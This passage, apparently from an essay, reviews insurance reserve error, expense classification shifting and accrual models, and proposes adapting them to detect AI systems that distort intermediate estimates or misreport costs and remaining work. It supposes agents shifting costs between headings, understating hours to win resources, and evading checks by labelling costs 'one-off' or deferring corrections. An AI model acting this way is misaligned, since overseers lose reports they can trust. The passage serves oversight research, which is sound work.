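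However, under-reserving improves eight of the 12 ratios. A struggling insurer that under-reserves will therefore tend to have fewer violations, even if its reasons have nothing to do with the ratios. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, tested several incentives together and, as Eastman explains, included each insurer's predicted probability of insolvency. They confirmed that weak insurers under-reserve more, but doubted that insurers do so to avoid scrutiny. They also found no evidence that insurers manage reserves to avoid reporting a loss, contrary to a 2003 study by Beaver, McNichols and Nelson.

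Grace and Leverty did find that insurers increase reserves for tax purposes, which supports one of the two incentives in the later study by Goh and colleagues.

From 2012, US insurers had to record a liability for tax deductions that the IRS might disallow if it had all the relevant information. Private insurers' reserve errors then fell by 0.8 to 1.1 percent of total assets relative to those of public insurers, according to the abstract quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings from Lingnan University in Risk Management Provides New Insights*. The fall was smaller for insurers that the IRS monitored less. The rule didn't make claims easier to estimate, so a drop in honest mistakes is an unlikely explanation for the change.

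In Weiss and colleagues' data from 1999 to 2010, in-house actuaries certified about 60 percent of US property and casualty reserves. Insurers with in-house actuaries under-reserved more than those with outside actuaries, especially if they were financially weak. Pressure from managers could explain this, but the researchers also found bias at healthy insurers, where they had expected none. They repeated the analysis on matched pairs, but insurers choose who certifies their reserves, so the two groups may still differ in other ways.

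A prediction is useful only if it specifies the direction of the errors before anyone sees them. Otherwise, researchers could choose an explanation afterwards and count errors in either direction as manipulation. For example, regulators control insurance prices in some states. Nelson argued in 2000 that this gives insurers a reason to under-reserve, to persuade regulators that they can afford to charge less, and found evidence for it. Grace and Leverty argued in 2010 that insurers would over-reserve instead, to show that the permitted prices were too low, and found evidence for that after accounting for more incentives.

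### How long to wait for the truth

The five-year window comes from Forbes's 1970 study of injury claims from car accidents between 1944 and 1961. Forbes thought four years of revisions were enough because insurers would have settled 97 to 100 percent of the claims by then. But Schneider, Feldhaus and Kazenski (1992), in *Empirical Evidence for Alternative Loss Development Horizons*, point out that liability insurance, which takes longer to pay out, had since become a larger part of the business. They found that a short window is enough to detect bias across a sample of insurers, but that measuring one insurer's error accurately requires a substantially longer window.

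The length of the window can make a large difference. Five years after the end of 2002, Nationwide had raised its estimate for accidents up to that date by $310 million. After nine years, the increase was $421 million.

Barth, Eastman and Eckles (2019), in *It's About Time*, examined each major line and concluded that even ten years, the longest period in Schedule P, may be too short to establish the final cost in most of them. But they suggest that short periods may be better for finding deliberate manipulation. One reason could be that later revisions also reflect unpredictable court rulings and inflation, which would obscure a manager's smaller adjustment.

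Lines are also hard to compare because five years of revisions reveal nearly the whole cost of car damage but much less of the cost of workers' compensation. According to the IRS, Schedule P required only two years of data for some lines until 2024. Researchers also define the error differently. Some subtract only what the insurer has paid after five years, instead of the revised estimate. This method makes claims that are still open look like over-reserving, and lines that settle slowly have more of them. Grace and Leverty found that many earlier conclusions depended on the definition.

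The insurer also makes the revised estimate, so a manager can keep a distortion in place through several revisions until the insurer has paid the claims.

Even complete payment records don't reveal intent. Best's Review's *Loss-Reserve Deductions* (2011) reports that the IRS accused some insurers of deliberately overstating reserves to increase their deductions, and cited a recent pattern of reserve releases across the industry. A release shows that an insurer now thinks its estimate was too high, but not that anyone knew this when the estimate was made. If claims had been unexpectedly low across the industry, honest insurers would have released reserves too.

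### Using hindsight on AI estimates

To use this method on AI reasoning, an overseer needs many comparable cases, a source other than the model for the true value of each component, and a prediction of which components the system would benefit from distorting.

Repeated business estimates could meet these conditions. Suppose an AI system forecasts a shop chain's weekly sales of each product. Each forecast can later be compared with the sales recorded at the tills, which gives 52 comparisons per product in a year. If the system earns a higher score for keeping certain products in stock, the overseer can predict which forecasts will be too high. Cost estimates for software projects could also work if the company logs the hours spent on each part. One-off estimates don't meet the conditions because they provide too few cases, and mathematical proofs don't because there is no later measurement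 to compare them with.

Some AI experiments already have part of what the method needs. Gull and colleagues had the correct intermediate values, but gave the models no incentive to distort one value more than another. Arcuschin and colleagues did change which facts would suit an answer, by reversing the questions. None of the AI studies above compares components with later outcomes to look for a pattern that an incentive predicts, so the method's value for AI is an inference from insurance.

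Insurance researchers can't observe what an insurer would have reported in 2006 under a different tax code, but someone testing an AI model can ask it the same question with and without an incentive. In the electric-vehicle estimate, for example, half of the prompts could mention that a region qualifies for a grant if it has more than 800,000 vehicles. The other half should mention the same number without a grant, because the number alone might influence the estimate.

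Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both groups. If the vehicle count is higher on average in the grant group, the incentive probably caused the difference. If the energy per charge is also lower and the total stays the same, the distortions cancel.

Such a test takes many runs. Suppose the model's vehicle counts typically miss by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction, and the grant raises them by about 10 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the spread is s = 0.5 and the shift is δ = 0.1. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

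n = 2 × (2.8 × s/δ)² = 2 × 14² ≈ 390

independent estimates. Using the same regions in both groups would lower this number, because each region's particular difficulties would affect both sides of the comparison.

The pattern is harder to predict for an AI system already in use. Tax factors are public, but no table lists what the system gains from each number it writes. Its developer knows what training rewarded, but the model may have learned to pursue something else. An overseer who assumes the wrong incentive may check the wrong components, so finding no pattern there would be weak evidence of honesty.

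## Expenses relabelled so that profit does not change

A company that puts an expense under the wrong heading still reports the correct profit, because it subtracts the same amount from revenue either way. This differs from an insurer shifting money between reserves, where the total stays correct only if the two errors match.

Companies list their everyday costs, such as materials, wages and marketing, first on the income statement. Revenue minus these costs is core earnings. Special items, listed further down, cover unusual or infrequent costs, such as those of closing a factory. Classification shifting means moving an ordinary expense into special items, which makes core earnings look higher but leaves net income, the final profit, unchanged.

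*Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006) gives the example of Borden, a US food company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission determined that Borden had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge. This understated marketing expenses by $192 million and overstated the restructuring charge by the same amount, so the two errors add up to zero.

Borden's eventual correction moved $145.5 million of its 1992 charge back into operating expenses, which left that year's net result unchanged. But it also removed another $119.3 million from the charge, which reduced the year's loss because those costs belonged to 1993 or to programmes Borden had cancelled.

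An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows why a company might bother:

| | Correct headings | $20 million relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Core expenses | 900 | 880 |
| Core earnings | 100 | 120 |
| Special items | 50 | 70 |
| Profit before tax | 50 | 50 |

Investors expect core earnings to continue and special items to go away, so they might forecast a profit of 120 next year instead of 100. Analysts also tend to leave special items out of their forecasts, so a company can meet a forecast by relabelling ordinary expenses as special items.

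Hindsight is less useful for detecting relabelled expenses than it is in insurance, because the company has already paid the expense and no later payment will show which heading was right. Relabelling also doesn't reduce next year's profit, whereas booking revenue early leaves less to report later.

### Predicting core earnings

McVay therefore had to estimate what core earnings should have been. The data contain 76,901 observations from 1989 to 2003, each for one company in one year. Simply comparing core earnings between companies with and without large special items would have been misleading, because companies with large special items are usually doing badly. Where special items were at least 5 percent of sales, core earnings averaged −14.0 percent of sales, compared with 9.5 percent for the other observations.

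The method, which adapts the Jones model for spotting unusual accruals, works like this:

1. For each industry and year, fit a formula that predicts a company's core earnings as a share of sales. The inputs are its core earnings the year before, its sales growth, its sales relative to its operating assets, and its accruals in both years.
2. Subtract the prediction from the reported figure to get unexpected core earnings. The formula for each company uses only data from the others.
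3. Test whether unexpected core earnings rise with special items.

Each extra dollar of special items came with 2.2 cents of unexpected core earnings, so McVay estimated that 2.2 percent of special items were really ordinary expenses. Among companies with large special items, these relabelled expenses averaged $1.66 million a year, or almost three cents per share.

Special items averaged 2.7 percent of sales, so the shifted amount was about 0.06 percent of sales, which is tiny next to the prediction errors' standard deviation of 14.8 percent. The method can show a tendency across thousands of companies, but not which of them relabelled expenses.

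The estimate was higher for companies that shifting would have helped most. It was about 4 percent of special items for companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent. For those that also had a high market value relative to their book value, it was 16.2 percent. Investors expect such companies to grow, and their share prices can fall sharply after a missed forecast. The increase disappeared when McVay included every company that met its forecast, by any margin, so good performance alone doesn't explain it.

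### Whether the improvement lasts

A restructuring can also make a company more efficient, which would raise core earnings without any relabelling. To separate the two explanations, McVay looked at the following year, when a relabelled expense comes back but a real saving should last.

For each dollar of special items, the change in core earnings the next year was 1.0 cent lower than a second formula predicted, so a little under half of the 2.2-cent improvement disappeared. Among companies with large special items, the entire improvement disappeared.

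Companies that report special items every year can hide the reversal. Kodak had "nonrecurring" losses in 10 of 12 years. In the full sample, the reversal was 2.6 cents when a company had no special items the next year and close to zero when it had some. A test that looks for the reversal would therefore miss a company that relabels the same expense every year.

McVay also read the accounts behind 190 cases of large special items at big US companies. Some of these items, such as merger costs, could easily hide ordinary expenses, while others, such as a loss on the sale of an asset, could not. Each dollar of the first kind came with 27 cents of unexpected core earnings, and 13 cents of that disappeared the next year. The second kind had no clear effect at first, and core earnings then rose more than expected, as they might after a real improvement.

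A temporary cut in spending could produce the same reversal. Suppose a struggling company cancels its advertising in the year it restructures and resumes it a year later. Core earnings rise and then fall, even though every expense is under the right heading. McVay found signs of shifting at strong companies as well as weak ones, and her results held when she controlled for changes in research spending.

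Nagar and Sen (2016), in *Classification Shifting*, controlled more fully for decisions that change discretionary spending and inventory. They still found shifting between 1990 and 2010, with more after 2000. But they concluded that McVay's model seems to overstate the amount of shifting because it doesn't control well enough for poor performance.

### The problem with accruals

A more serious objection is that the accruals in McVay's formula include write-offs. She measured accruals as net income minus cash from operations. If a company writes $100 off the value of a factory, its net income falls but its cash doesn't, so its accruals fall by $100. In the typical industry and year, the formula lowers predicted core earnings by about 18 cents for each dollar that accruals fall. The write-off would therefore create about $18 of "unexpected" core earnings even if the company relabelled nothing.

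McVay tested this by changing how the formula measured accruals. The table gives the change in unexpected core earnings, in cents, for each dollar of special items:

| Accruals in the formula | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Net income minus operating cash (main version) | +2.2 | −1.0 |
| The same, minus estimated non-cash special items | −3.2 | +1.0 |
| Core earnings minus operating cash | −6.9 | +5.2 |
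| None | −17.4 | +6.0 |

Only the main version gives the pattern expected from shifting. McVay's explanation is that accruals also reflect how badly a company is doing. Without accruals, the formula's predictions for struggling companies are too high, and the companies' shortfall against those predictions hides any shifting.

There is some support for this. Without accruals in the formula, the same-year effect was still positive, at 4.1 cents, for companies whose core earnings weren't negative. In the 190 cases McVay checked by hand, the effect for items that could hide expenses was 9.2 cents, which could be due to chance, and the reversal was strong. But the main result depends on a control that special items themselves affect, a limitation McVay acknowledged.

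Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, replied with a model that doesn't depend on the accruals in special items, and used quarterly data. They found that shifting was more likely in the fourth quarter than in the other three. A bias that stayed the same all year couldn't explain that difference, though year-end special items may also differ in kind. They also found more evidence of shifting when companies had less room to manipulate accruals, and when shifting helped them reach earnings targets.

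Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, tested the accruals objection with another model. They rejected the claim that including accruals causes bias and again found strong evidence of shifting. There is therefore stronger evidence that shifting occurs than McVay's tests alone provided, but the 2.2 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

### Deception or information

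The pattern might not involve deception. In the mathematical model in *A Theory of Classification*, a company knows how long each gain and loss will last, but investors don't. The company can choose where to divide core items from special ones, as long as every core item lasts longer than every special one.

If a company has one gain and an equal loss, the rule lets it report the gain as core and the loss as special only when the gain is more lasting. Investors who see this arrangement therefore learn that the gain is more lasting, even though core earnings look better than the total. In this model, losses tend to end up in special items without any misreporting.

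This could explain why special items are so often losses. It explains the reversal less well, because a true one-off expense wouldn't return the next year. But the rule only requires special items to be less lasting than core items, so a company could honestly classify a fairly lasting expense as special if its core items were more lasting still. That might account for part of the reversal.

Researchers also disagree about whether expense shifting misleads investors. *Income classification shifting and mispricing of core earnings* (Alfonso, Cheng and Pan, 2015) found that investors overestimated how long core earnings would last at companies that shifted expenses. Abdalla and Clubb found that investors responded to shifted expenses in a broadly rational way. *Do Investors Price Classification Shifting?* (Bansal and Ali, 2025) found inconsistent effects of expense shifting on share prices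 in Indian data.

In the newest related study, *Earnings Management and Price Informativeness*, He, Jiang and Xiong (2026) report that companies under pressure from their share price manage earnings through non-recurring gains and losses. This can change the total reported profit, so it isn't evidence of relabelling.

### Why auditors look less hard

Auditors have less reason to pursue an error that leaves profit unchanged, and relabelling is also hard to prove. They can confirm that a company paid a lawyer, but the invoice may not show whether the work was for a merger or for everyday business. Auditors also look for unusual profit margins, but as McVay points out, a company with large special items is often in decline, so its inflated core earnings may still look poor next to those of earlier years and competitors.

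Auditing rules still treat a mislabelled expense as an error when profit is unchanged, just as they still count errors that offset each other. *Core earnings management* (Eilifsen and Knivsflå, 2021) reports that, under the international standard, auditors are to consider how a wrong heading affects subtotals, key ratios and loan conditions. The US standard specifically mentions confusion between recurring and non-recurring items. Both standards leave a lot to the auditor's judgment, and earlier studies disagree about whether large audit firms reduce the shifting of expenses between headings.

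Eilifsen and Knivsflå studied 285 Norwegian public companies from 2000 to 2015, focusing on the period before large share issues. Among clients of the four biggest audit firms, expense shifting was higher where manipulation of core accruals was lower. Companies choose their auditors, so this doesn't prove that the auditors caused the trade-off. But together with Fan and colleagues' result on accruals, the finding suggests that a stricter check on profit may push manipulation towards relabelling expenses, which leaves profit unchanged.

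### Looking for opposite surprises in AI work

No one seems to have tried McVay's approach on AI text, so what follows is an inference from accounting. The closest parallel is an AI agent that reports how it spent a known amount. Suppose a company uses an agent to process customer records and judges it by its routine costs, excluding one-off repairs. This month's computing bill is $1,000: $800 for routine work and $200 for repairs. The agent reports $700 for routine work and $300 for repairs, so the total still matches the bill.

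An overseer could look for this in three steps:

1. Predict each cost from information that the agent didn't write. The number of records could predict the routine cost, and a separate log of faults could predict the repairs.
2. Subtract each prediction from the reported cost. With accurate predictions, the surprises here are −$100 and +$100. Over many months, check whether surprises in the two costs tend to go in opposite directions.
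3. Look at a later month with the same number of records and no repairs. A real saving would keep the routine cost at $700, but a relabelled cost would return it to $800.

The second step has a simple mathematical basis. Let a and b be the surprises that would appear with honest reporting, and let m be the amount that the agent moves from routine costs to repairs. The observed surprises are a − m and b + m. If m is unrelated to a and b, then

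Cov(a − m, b + m) = Cov(a, b) − Var(m).

Covariance is negative when two quantities tend to move in opposite directions. Relabelling lowers the reported routine costs and raises the reported repairs by the same amount, m, so it pushes their covariance down. If m is the same every month, Var(m) is zero and the covariance doesn't change. The overseer then has to look at the averages, which will be too low by m for routine costs and too high by m for repairs.

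Careless predictions can create opposite surprises even if the agent is honest. If the overseer predicts the repairs by subtracting the predicted routine cost from the $1,000 bill, the predictions and the reported costs both add up to $1,000, so the surprises always cancel. McVay's accruals cause a related problem, because the prediction for one heading depends partly on what the company put under the other.

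Opposite surprises also don't show whether a shift was deliberate or an honest mistake about where a cost belongs. To help tell which, the overseer could borrow McVay's comparison with analysts' forecasts and check whether the shift is larger in months when the agent only just meets its cost target.

For an estimate that multiplies its components, such as the distorted vehicle estimate, the same test works on the logarithms of those components. As with any test for steering, the overseer has to include traces with wrong totals. The next task could be to estimate how much energy one charging station delivers in a day, given the number of charges. If the model repeatedly uses 20 kWh per charge in this task instead of the earlier 10, it may have used the lower figure only to reach the earlier total.

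An agent could still pass the check on later tasks by reporting repairs as a "one-off" cost every month, as Kodak did with its losses. The overseer should therefore also count how often the agent reports such costs.

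## Accrual tests and the reversal of past distortions

Relabelling an expense leaves each year's profit unchanged, but a company can report a higher profit this year by moving some from another year. Accruals give it room to do this because they rest largely on estimates, whereas bank statements confirm the cash.

*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives the example of a company that knows customers will fail to pay $10 of what they owe but leaves this cost out of its accounts. Reported profit is $10 too high this year and $10 too low next year, when the money doesn't arrive. The two errors cancel, so total reported profit over the two years is correct.

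Researchers call this earnings management. The term also covers changes to the business itself, such as cutting advertising to reach a profit target. *Earnings management*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a well-known case at the contact lens division of Bausch & Lomb. The division sold its distributors large quantities of lenses less than two weeks before the end of its 1993 financial year. Some employees had given distributors an unauthorised right to return the lenses, and the SEC found that the company had materially overstated its profit.

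### The Jones model

To find distorted accruals, a researcher first has to predict what the accruals would have been without distortion. Early studies used the company's average accruals or those of the year before as the prediction. But a growing company normally has more unpaid invoices and stock, so researchers using these methods can mistake growth for manipulation.

Jones dealt with this in 1991, in a study of companies that stood to gain protection from imports if their profits looked weak. The Jones model predicts accruals from changes in sales and the amount of equipment:

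TAₜ = α₁(1/Aₜ₋₁) + α₂ΔREVₜ + α₃PPEₜ + εₜ

- TAₜ is total accruals in year t. It equals the rise in current assets other than cash, minus the rise in current liabilities other than short-term debt, minus depreciation.
- Aₜ₋₁ is total assets at the end of the previous year.
- ΔREVₜ is the change in revenue from the previous year.
- PPEₜ is property, plant and equipment before depreciation.
- α₁, α₂ and α₃ are coefficients that the researcher estimates.
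- εₜ is the residual, the part of accruals that the formula doesn't explain.

Dividing TA, ΔREV and PPE by Aₜ₋₁ makes large and small companies comparable. The term 1/Aₜ₋₁ is a constant divided by Aₜ₋₁ too.

The researcher fits the formula to the company's other years, or to other companies in its industry, and uses it to predict accruals in the year under test. The predicted amount is called nondiscretionary accruals, and actual accruals minus that amount are called discretionary accruals. Despite the name, discretionary accruals include honest mistakes and anything else the formula leaves out, as well as managers' choices.

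When a company invents sales on credit, the false revenue raises the accruals the model predicts, so part of the distortion looks normal. In 1995, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested a modified version that replaces ΔREV with ΔREV − ΔREC in the year under test, where ΔREC is the change in the money customers owe, also divided by Aₜ₋₁. This version treats any growth in unpaid sales as suspicious, even when the sales are real.

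Here is an invented company:

| | $ million | Share of opening assets |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| Rise in revenue | 100 | 0.100 |
| Rise in money owed by customers | 40 | 0.040 |
| Property, plant and equipment | 500 | 0.500 |
| Rise in current assets other than cash | 60 | 0.060 |
| Rise in current liabilities other than short-term debt | 30 | 0.030 |
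| Depreciation | 40 | 0.040 |
| Total accruals (60 − 30 − 40) | −10 | −0.010 |

Suppose the company's earlier years give α₁ = 2, α₂ = 0.10 and α₃ = −0.08. The last is negative because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. The Jones model then predicts accruals of

2/1,000 + 0.10 × 0.100 − 0.08 × 0.500 = −0.028.

Discretionary accruals are −0.010 − (−0.028) = 0.018, or $18 million. In the modified version, the revenue term is 0.10 × (0.100 − 0.040) = 0.006, so the prediction is −0.032 and discretionary accruals are $22 million.

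Neither figure is good evidence against this company. *Earnings management* reran the 1995 tests on US companies from 1950 to 1991. For the median company, the Jones estimate had a standard error of 7.3 percent of assets, while the $18 million is only 1.8 percent of this company's assets.

### Two errors in the same year

Now suppose the company values its unsold goods $8 million too high, which raises profit, and sets aside $8 million too much for warranty repairs, which lowers it. Current assets rise by $68 million instead of $60 million, and current liabilities by $38 million instead of $30 million. Total accruals are still 68 − 38 − 40 = −10. Revenue, equipment and customers' debts haven't changed either, so both versions of the model give the same discretionary accruals as before.

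If one of the errors had been in the money owed by customers, the modified version's result would have changed slightly, because it uses that figure separately. An $8 million overstatement of that figure would raise discretionary accruals by 0.10 × 8 = $0.8 million, which is far too little to notice.

Offsetting accruals are common in ordinary accounts. In *The effect of accrual heterogeneity on accrual quality inferences*, Dechow, Larson and Resutek (2021) collected more than 100,000 accrual items that a standard research database combines into one figure, "funds from operations, other". They sorted the items into 32 types, including bad debts, warranty reserves and currency adjustments. A growing number of companies reported more than five of these items, and many of the items offset each other in the combined figure. The items follow different accounting rules, so these offsets are normal.

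A separate prediction for each component would reveal the two $8 million errors if it were accurate enough, but that accuracy is hard to achieve. Bloomfield, Gerakos and Kovrijnykh (2015), in *Accrual reversals and cash conversion*, split accruals into components to estimate how much of each turned into cash. Their results became noisier, and they decided the extra detail wasn't worth it.

The two errors may also become visible later if they reverse at different speeds. Suppose the company sells the overvalued goods next year but releases the extra warranty money evenly over two years. Total accruals are then $8 million − $4 million = $4 million too low next year and $4 million too high the year after. If both errors reverse fully in the same year, they cancel again.

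### False alarms among unusual companies

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five accrual models, including both versions above, on four kinds of sample. One contained 1,000 randomly chosen company-years, where a test at the 5 percent significance level should raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. The other three kinds were companies with extreme financial performance, companies whose accounts the researchers had distorted by a known amount, and companies that had faced SEC enforcement. Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2002) report in *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* that all five models raised too many false alarms among companies with extreme financial performance.

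The textbook's rerun produced too many false alarms even among random companies. The Jones model wrongly indicated overstated profit in 10.3 percent of cases, and the modified version in 10.6 percent. This may be partly because the rerun left out a correction for the extra uncertainty of predicting a new year. When the researchers inserted overstatements of less than 10 percent of assets, the models generally detected well below half of them.

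Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with extreme performance using a simplified company that sells a fraction α of its goods on credit. Its accruals equal α times the change in sales. If sales changes are unpredictable, expected accruals are zero. But a company that has just had an exceptional year may keep growing or fall back to normal, which makes its later accruals predictable. Jones's revenue term doesn't fully capture this effect.

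Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, give another reason, which has to do with how researchers choose companies. Reported profit is true profit plus an error, so companies with very high reported profits will tend to be those whose errors were positive. If true profit and the error are independent, with variances σ₀² and σ²_d, the expected error for a company whose reported profit is x above average is

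x × σ²_d / (σ₀² + σ²_d).

For example, suppose true profit has a standard deviation of 8 percent of assets and honest errors have a standard deviation of 4 percent. A company reporting profit 10 percentage points above average then has an expected error of 10 × 16/80 = 2 points, even though nobody manipulated the accounts. Selecting traces for their correct answers creates a similar bias.

Kothari and colleagues address this problem by matching companies on performance. For each company under suspicion, they find another in the same industry with a similar return on assets (profit divided by assets) and subtract its discretionary accruals from those of the suspected company. If the invented company's match has discretionary accruals of 1.5 percent of assets, only 0.3 percentage points of its own 1.8 percent remain. With matching, they also don't have to assume that accruals rise in a straight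 line with performance.

The matched company might be manipulating its accounts as well. The comparison therefore shows whether the suspected companies distort their profits more than similar ones do, not whether they distort them at all. Matching also makes real distortions harder to find, because the second company adds its own noise. Feng, Shan and Taylor (2017), in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, compare detection rates from the published version of Kothari and colleagues' paper:

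| Overstatement, as a share of assets | Modified Jones model | With performance matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 12.8% |
| 2% | 38.0% | 26.8% |
| 4% | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These rates apply to samples of companies, not to individual companies. Average profit is about 4 percent of assets, so the last row represents an overstatement as large as a typical company's profit.

Performance matching doesn't remove every false alarm either. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017) found in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* that common Jones-type models don't control adequately for growth in quarterly data. Accruals rise with growth, but not linearly.

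Fiechter and Wallmeier recommend adding profitability to the modified Jones model when the researcher selected companies by reported profit, and adding cash flow instead when the sample is random. In their simulations with US data, the choice of model mattered little for random samples, but the wrong model could bias the results for samples selected by profit.

### Looking for the reversal

Dechow, Hutton and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, used the fact that distorted accruals have to reverse. A researcher who knows roughly when the reversal should happen can test for an unusual rise in accruals followed by an unusual fall. This increased the test's power, or its chance of detecting a real distortion, by around 40 percent.

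In its simplest form, the test compares two years:

TAₜ = a + b·Mₜ + c·Nₜ + controls + εₜ

M is 1 in the year the researcher expects the distortion, and N is 1 in the year the researcher expects it to reverse. Each is 0 in all other years. The controls can be those of the Jones model. An ordinary test checks only whether b is above zero, while the reversal test checks whether b − c is above zero.

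Suppose a fast-growing company has accruals 3 points above the prediction in both years. An ordinary test would flag it, but the difference between the two years, b − c, is 3 − 3 = 0. For a company that overstates its accruals by 3 points in the first year and has to reverse the overstatement in the second, the difference is 3 − (−3) = 6. The comparison therefore cancels the effect of any factor missing from the model that affects both years equally. It doesn't cancel the effect of a one-year boom in orders, which can also raise accruals and then lower them.

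The extra power comes from the signal increasing more than the noise. A distortion of size m changes the difference between the two years by 2m. If the noise in each year is independent with standard deviation s, the noise in the difference is √2 × s. The ratio of signal to noise therefore rises from m/s to √2 × m/s, an improvement of 41 percent. This improvement is a different measure from the 40 percent gain in power, which also depends on the size of the distortion.

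Honest accruals also reverse, so the noise isn't independent from year to year. For example, an accrual disappears when the customer pays the invoice. Bloomfield and colleagues found that unexpected accruals were consistent with full reversal within one year at 73 percent of companies, and within three years at 95 percent. If honest accruals are uₜ − uₜ₋₁, where each u is a new random amount that reverses the next year, the noise in the two-year difference is larger and the ratio improves by only about 15 percent. A model that includes the honest reversals can do better than simple subtraction.

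A reversal alone therefore isn't evidence of manipulation. How the accrual ended is more informative. A real invoice usually turns into cash, while an invented one eventually has to be written off. Among companies whose accruals reversed within a year, Bloomfield and colleagues found that each dollar of unexpected accruals brought in an average of 95 cents in cash the next year. Companies that converted less of these accruals into cash were more likely to face SEC enforcement.

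The test also has to assume the right reversal period. Feng and colleagues report that Gerakos (2012), in *Discussion of Detecting Earnings Management*, argued that specifying this period in advance is difficult in theory and impossible when monitoring companies in real time. A company can also postpone the net reversal. If it overstates accruals by $8 million every year, the reversal of the previous year's overstatement cancels the new one, so total accruals look normal from the second year until the company stops.

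Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, studied companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. Accruals were already unusually high in the years before the misstatement, so comparing those years with the misstatement years revealed little. The reversal in the years afterwards was particularly important for detection.

### How much of it is manipulation?

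Ball argued in 2013 that accounting researchers greatly exaggerate how common earnings management is. As Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek summarise his argument, the amounts of earnings management that studies imply are implausibly large, and it is odd that academics could find distortions in public data when auditors, who have much better information and good reason to look, apparently couldn't.

The rerun's standard error of 7.3 percent of assets is nearly twice the average profit of 4 percent. If most of the unexplained variation were manipulation, companies would routinely be moving amounts larger than their entire profit. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but model error is a much more believable explanation for most of the variation.

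Bloomfield and colleagues likewise interpret their residuals as timing differences. In one of their examples, a company buys goods for $50 on January 1 each year and sells them for $100 on December 31. If the sale slips by one day, the company ends the year with $50 of stock that it wouldn't normally have, even though nobody manipulated anything.

Uncertainty about the model itself adds to the false alarms. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem as largely unaddressed and proposes averaging the predictions of several models.

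In defence of the research, some manipulation certainly happens, and better tests find plausible amounts of it. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek looked at which part of profit reversed. Understating bad debts should lower the accrual part of the next year's profit, while cutting advertising should lower the cash part because the company loses sales. In one of their examples, a $100 cut in advertising reduces the next year's sales by $110.

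They first studied companies that reported a small increase in profit but no growth in sales. The pattern of reversals fitted a mix of about 65 percent accrual manipulation and 35 percent changes to the business. They then compared companies that just met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts with those that just missed, and found signs only of accrual manipulation. That makes sense because managers have little time to change the business in the last weeks of a quarter. The percentages depend on a simplified model in which every accrual distortion reverses fully in the next period, so they are better evidence of manipulation than of its exact amount.

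Other evidence of reversal has been less robust. An earlier study found that discretionary accruals were high around the time companies sold new shares and reversed afterwards. Kothari and colleagues repeated the analysis with performance matching and found smaller accruals and no reliable reversal.

Even a sound accrual model may miss too many misstatements to be useful to an auditor. Feng and colleagues set the alarm threshold by assuming that a missed overstatement costs 10 to 50 times as much as a false alarm. The accrual models still missed 84 percent of enforcement cases on average and falsely flagged 7 percent of other companies. A score that combined accruals with warning signs such as changes in inventory and bad-debt reserves missed about 25 percent or fewer, but raised more false alarms. Dechow, Ge and colleagues also found that raw accruals identified misstatements better than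 the residuals of the modified Jones model, with or without performance matching.

### Running estimates in AI projects

No bookkeeping rule requires a false number in a reasoning trace to be reversed later. If a model doubles the vehicle count and halves the energy per charge, both numbers can stay wrong indefinitely. A reversal test can work only if someone reuses an intermediate number, carries it forward or later measures the actual quantity, as insurers do when they revise their reserves.

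Long projects by AI agents can meet this condition. Suppose an agent is moving a company's software to a new system and reports each week how many hours of work remain. The test below is a proposal based on the accounting research and has no results on AI systems.

Let Rₜ be the hours that the agent reports as remaining at the end of week t, Hₜ the hours it worked that week, and Nₜ the hours needed for any new tasks the company added. The agent's revision to its earlier estimate is

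vₜ = Rₜ − (Rₜ₋₁ − Hₜ + Nₜ).

When the project is finished, R is zero. The revisions after week t must therefore add up to

(Hₜ₊₁ + … + H_T) − (Nₜ₊₁ + … + N_T) − Rₜ,

where T is the final week. This is the work that really remained in week t minus the work that the agent reported. If the agent's estimate was 25 hours too low, later revisions have to add 25 hours.

Now suppose the company reviews the project in week 8 and gives it extra computing power only if fewer than 200 hours remain. The true figure is 220 and the agent reports 195. An overseer could look for this across many projects as follows:

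1. Decide in advance which weeks have a review and when the correction should appear, for example within the next three weeks.
2. For each project, subtract the revision in the review week from the total of the revisions in the next three weeks. A distorted estimate produces a downward revision followed by upward ones, so the result should be high.
3. Compare it with similar projects that reported about the same number of hours in week 8 but had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

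The third step guards against the selection problem that Fiechter and Wallmeier describe. Projects that report just under 200 hours will include many honest underestimates, which the agent later corrects upwards. Without the comparison, the overseer would mistake these corrections for manipulation. Assigning the reward at random, as in the grant test for the vehicle estimate, would strengthen the comparison.

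The total can still hide errors that cancel within the same week, so the overseer should calculate revisions for each component too. In this example, the agent's estimates for testing and documentation are both wrong by eight hours:

| | Hours reported as remaining in week 8 | Hours actually needed | Sum of later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 52 | 60 | +8 |
| Documentation | 38 | 30 | −8 |
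| Total | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Revisions to the total may never reveal these errors, but the separate records must do so by the time both tasks are finished.

The hours have to come from a log that the agent can't edit. Otherwise it could record testing hours as documentation, much as companies relabel expenses. The company also has to decide what counts as a new task, because an agent could justify an upward revision by claiming the project had grown. The agent can also postpone the correction by keeping its estimate too low every week, so that the error becomes certain only when the project ends. If someone cancels the project before then, the correction may never appear.

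## Benford's law and the digits of invented numbers

The accounting tests described so far compare a number with something outside it, such as a later payment or a prediction (for accruals, usually one from a Jones-type model). Investigators can also look for invented numbers using only the numbers themselves. They count how many start with 1, how many with 2 and so on, and compare the counts with Benford's law, a formula for how often each first digit appears in many kinds of real data. According to the law, the share of numbers that start with the digit d is

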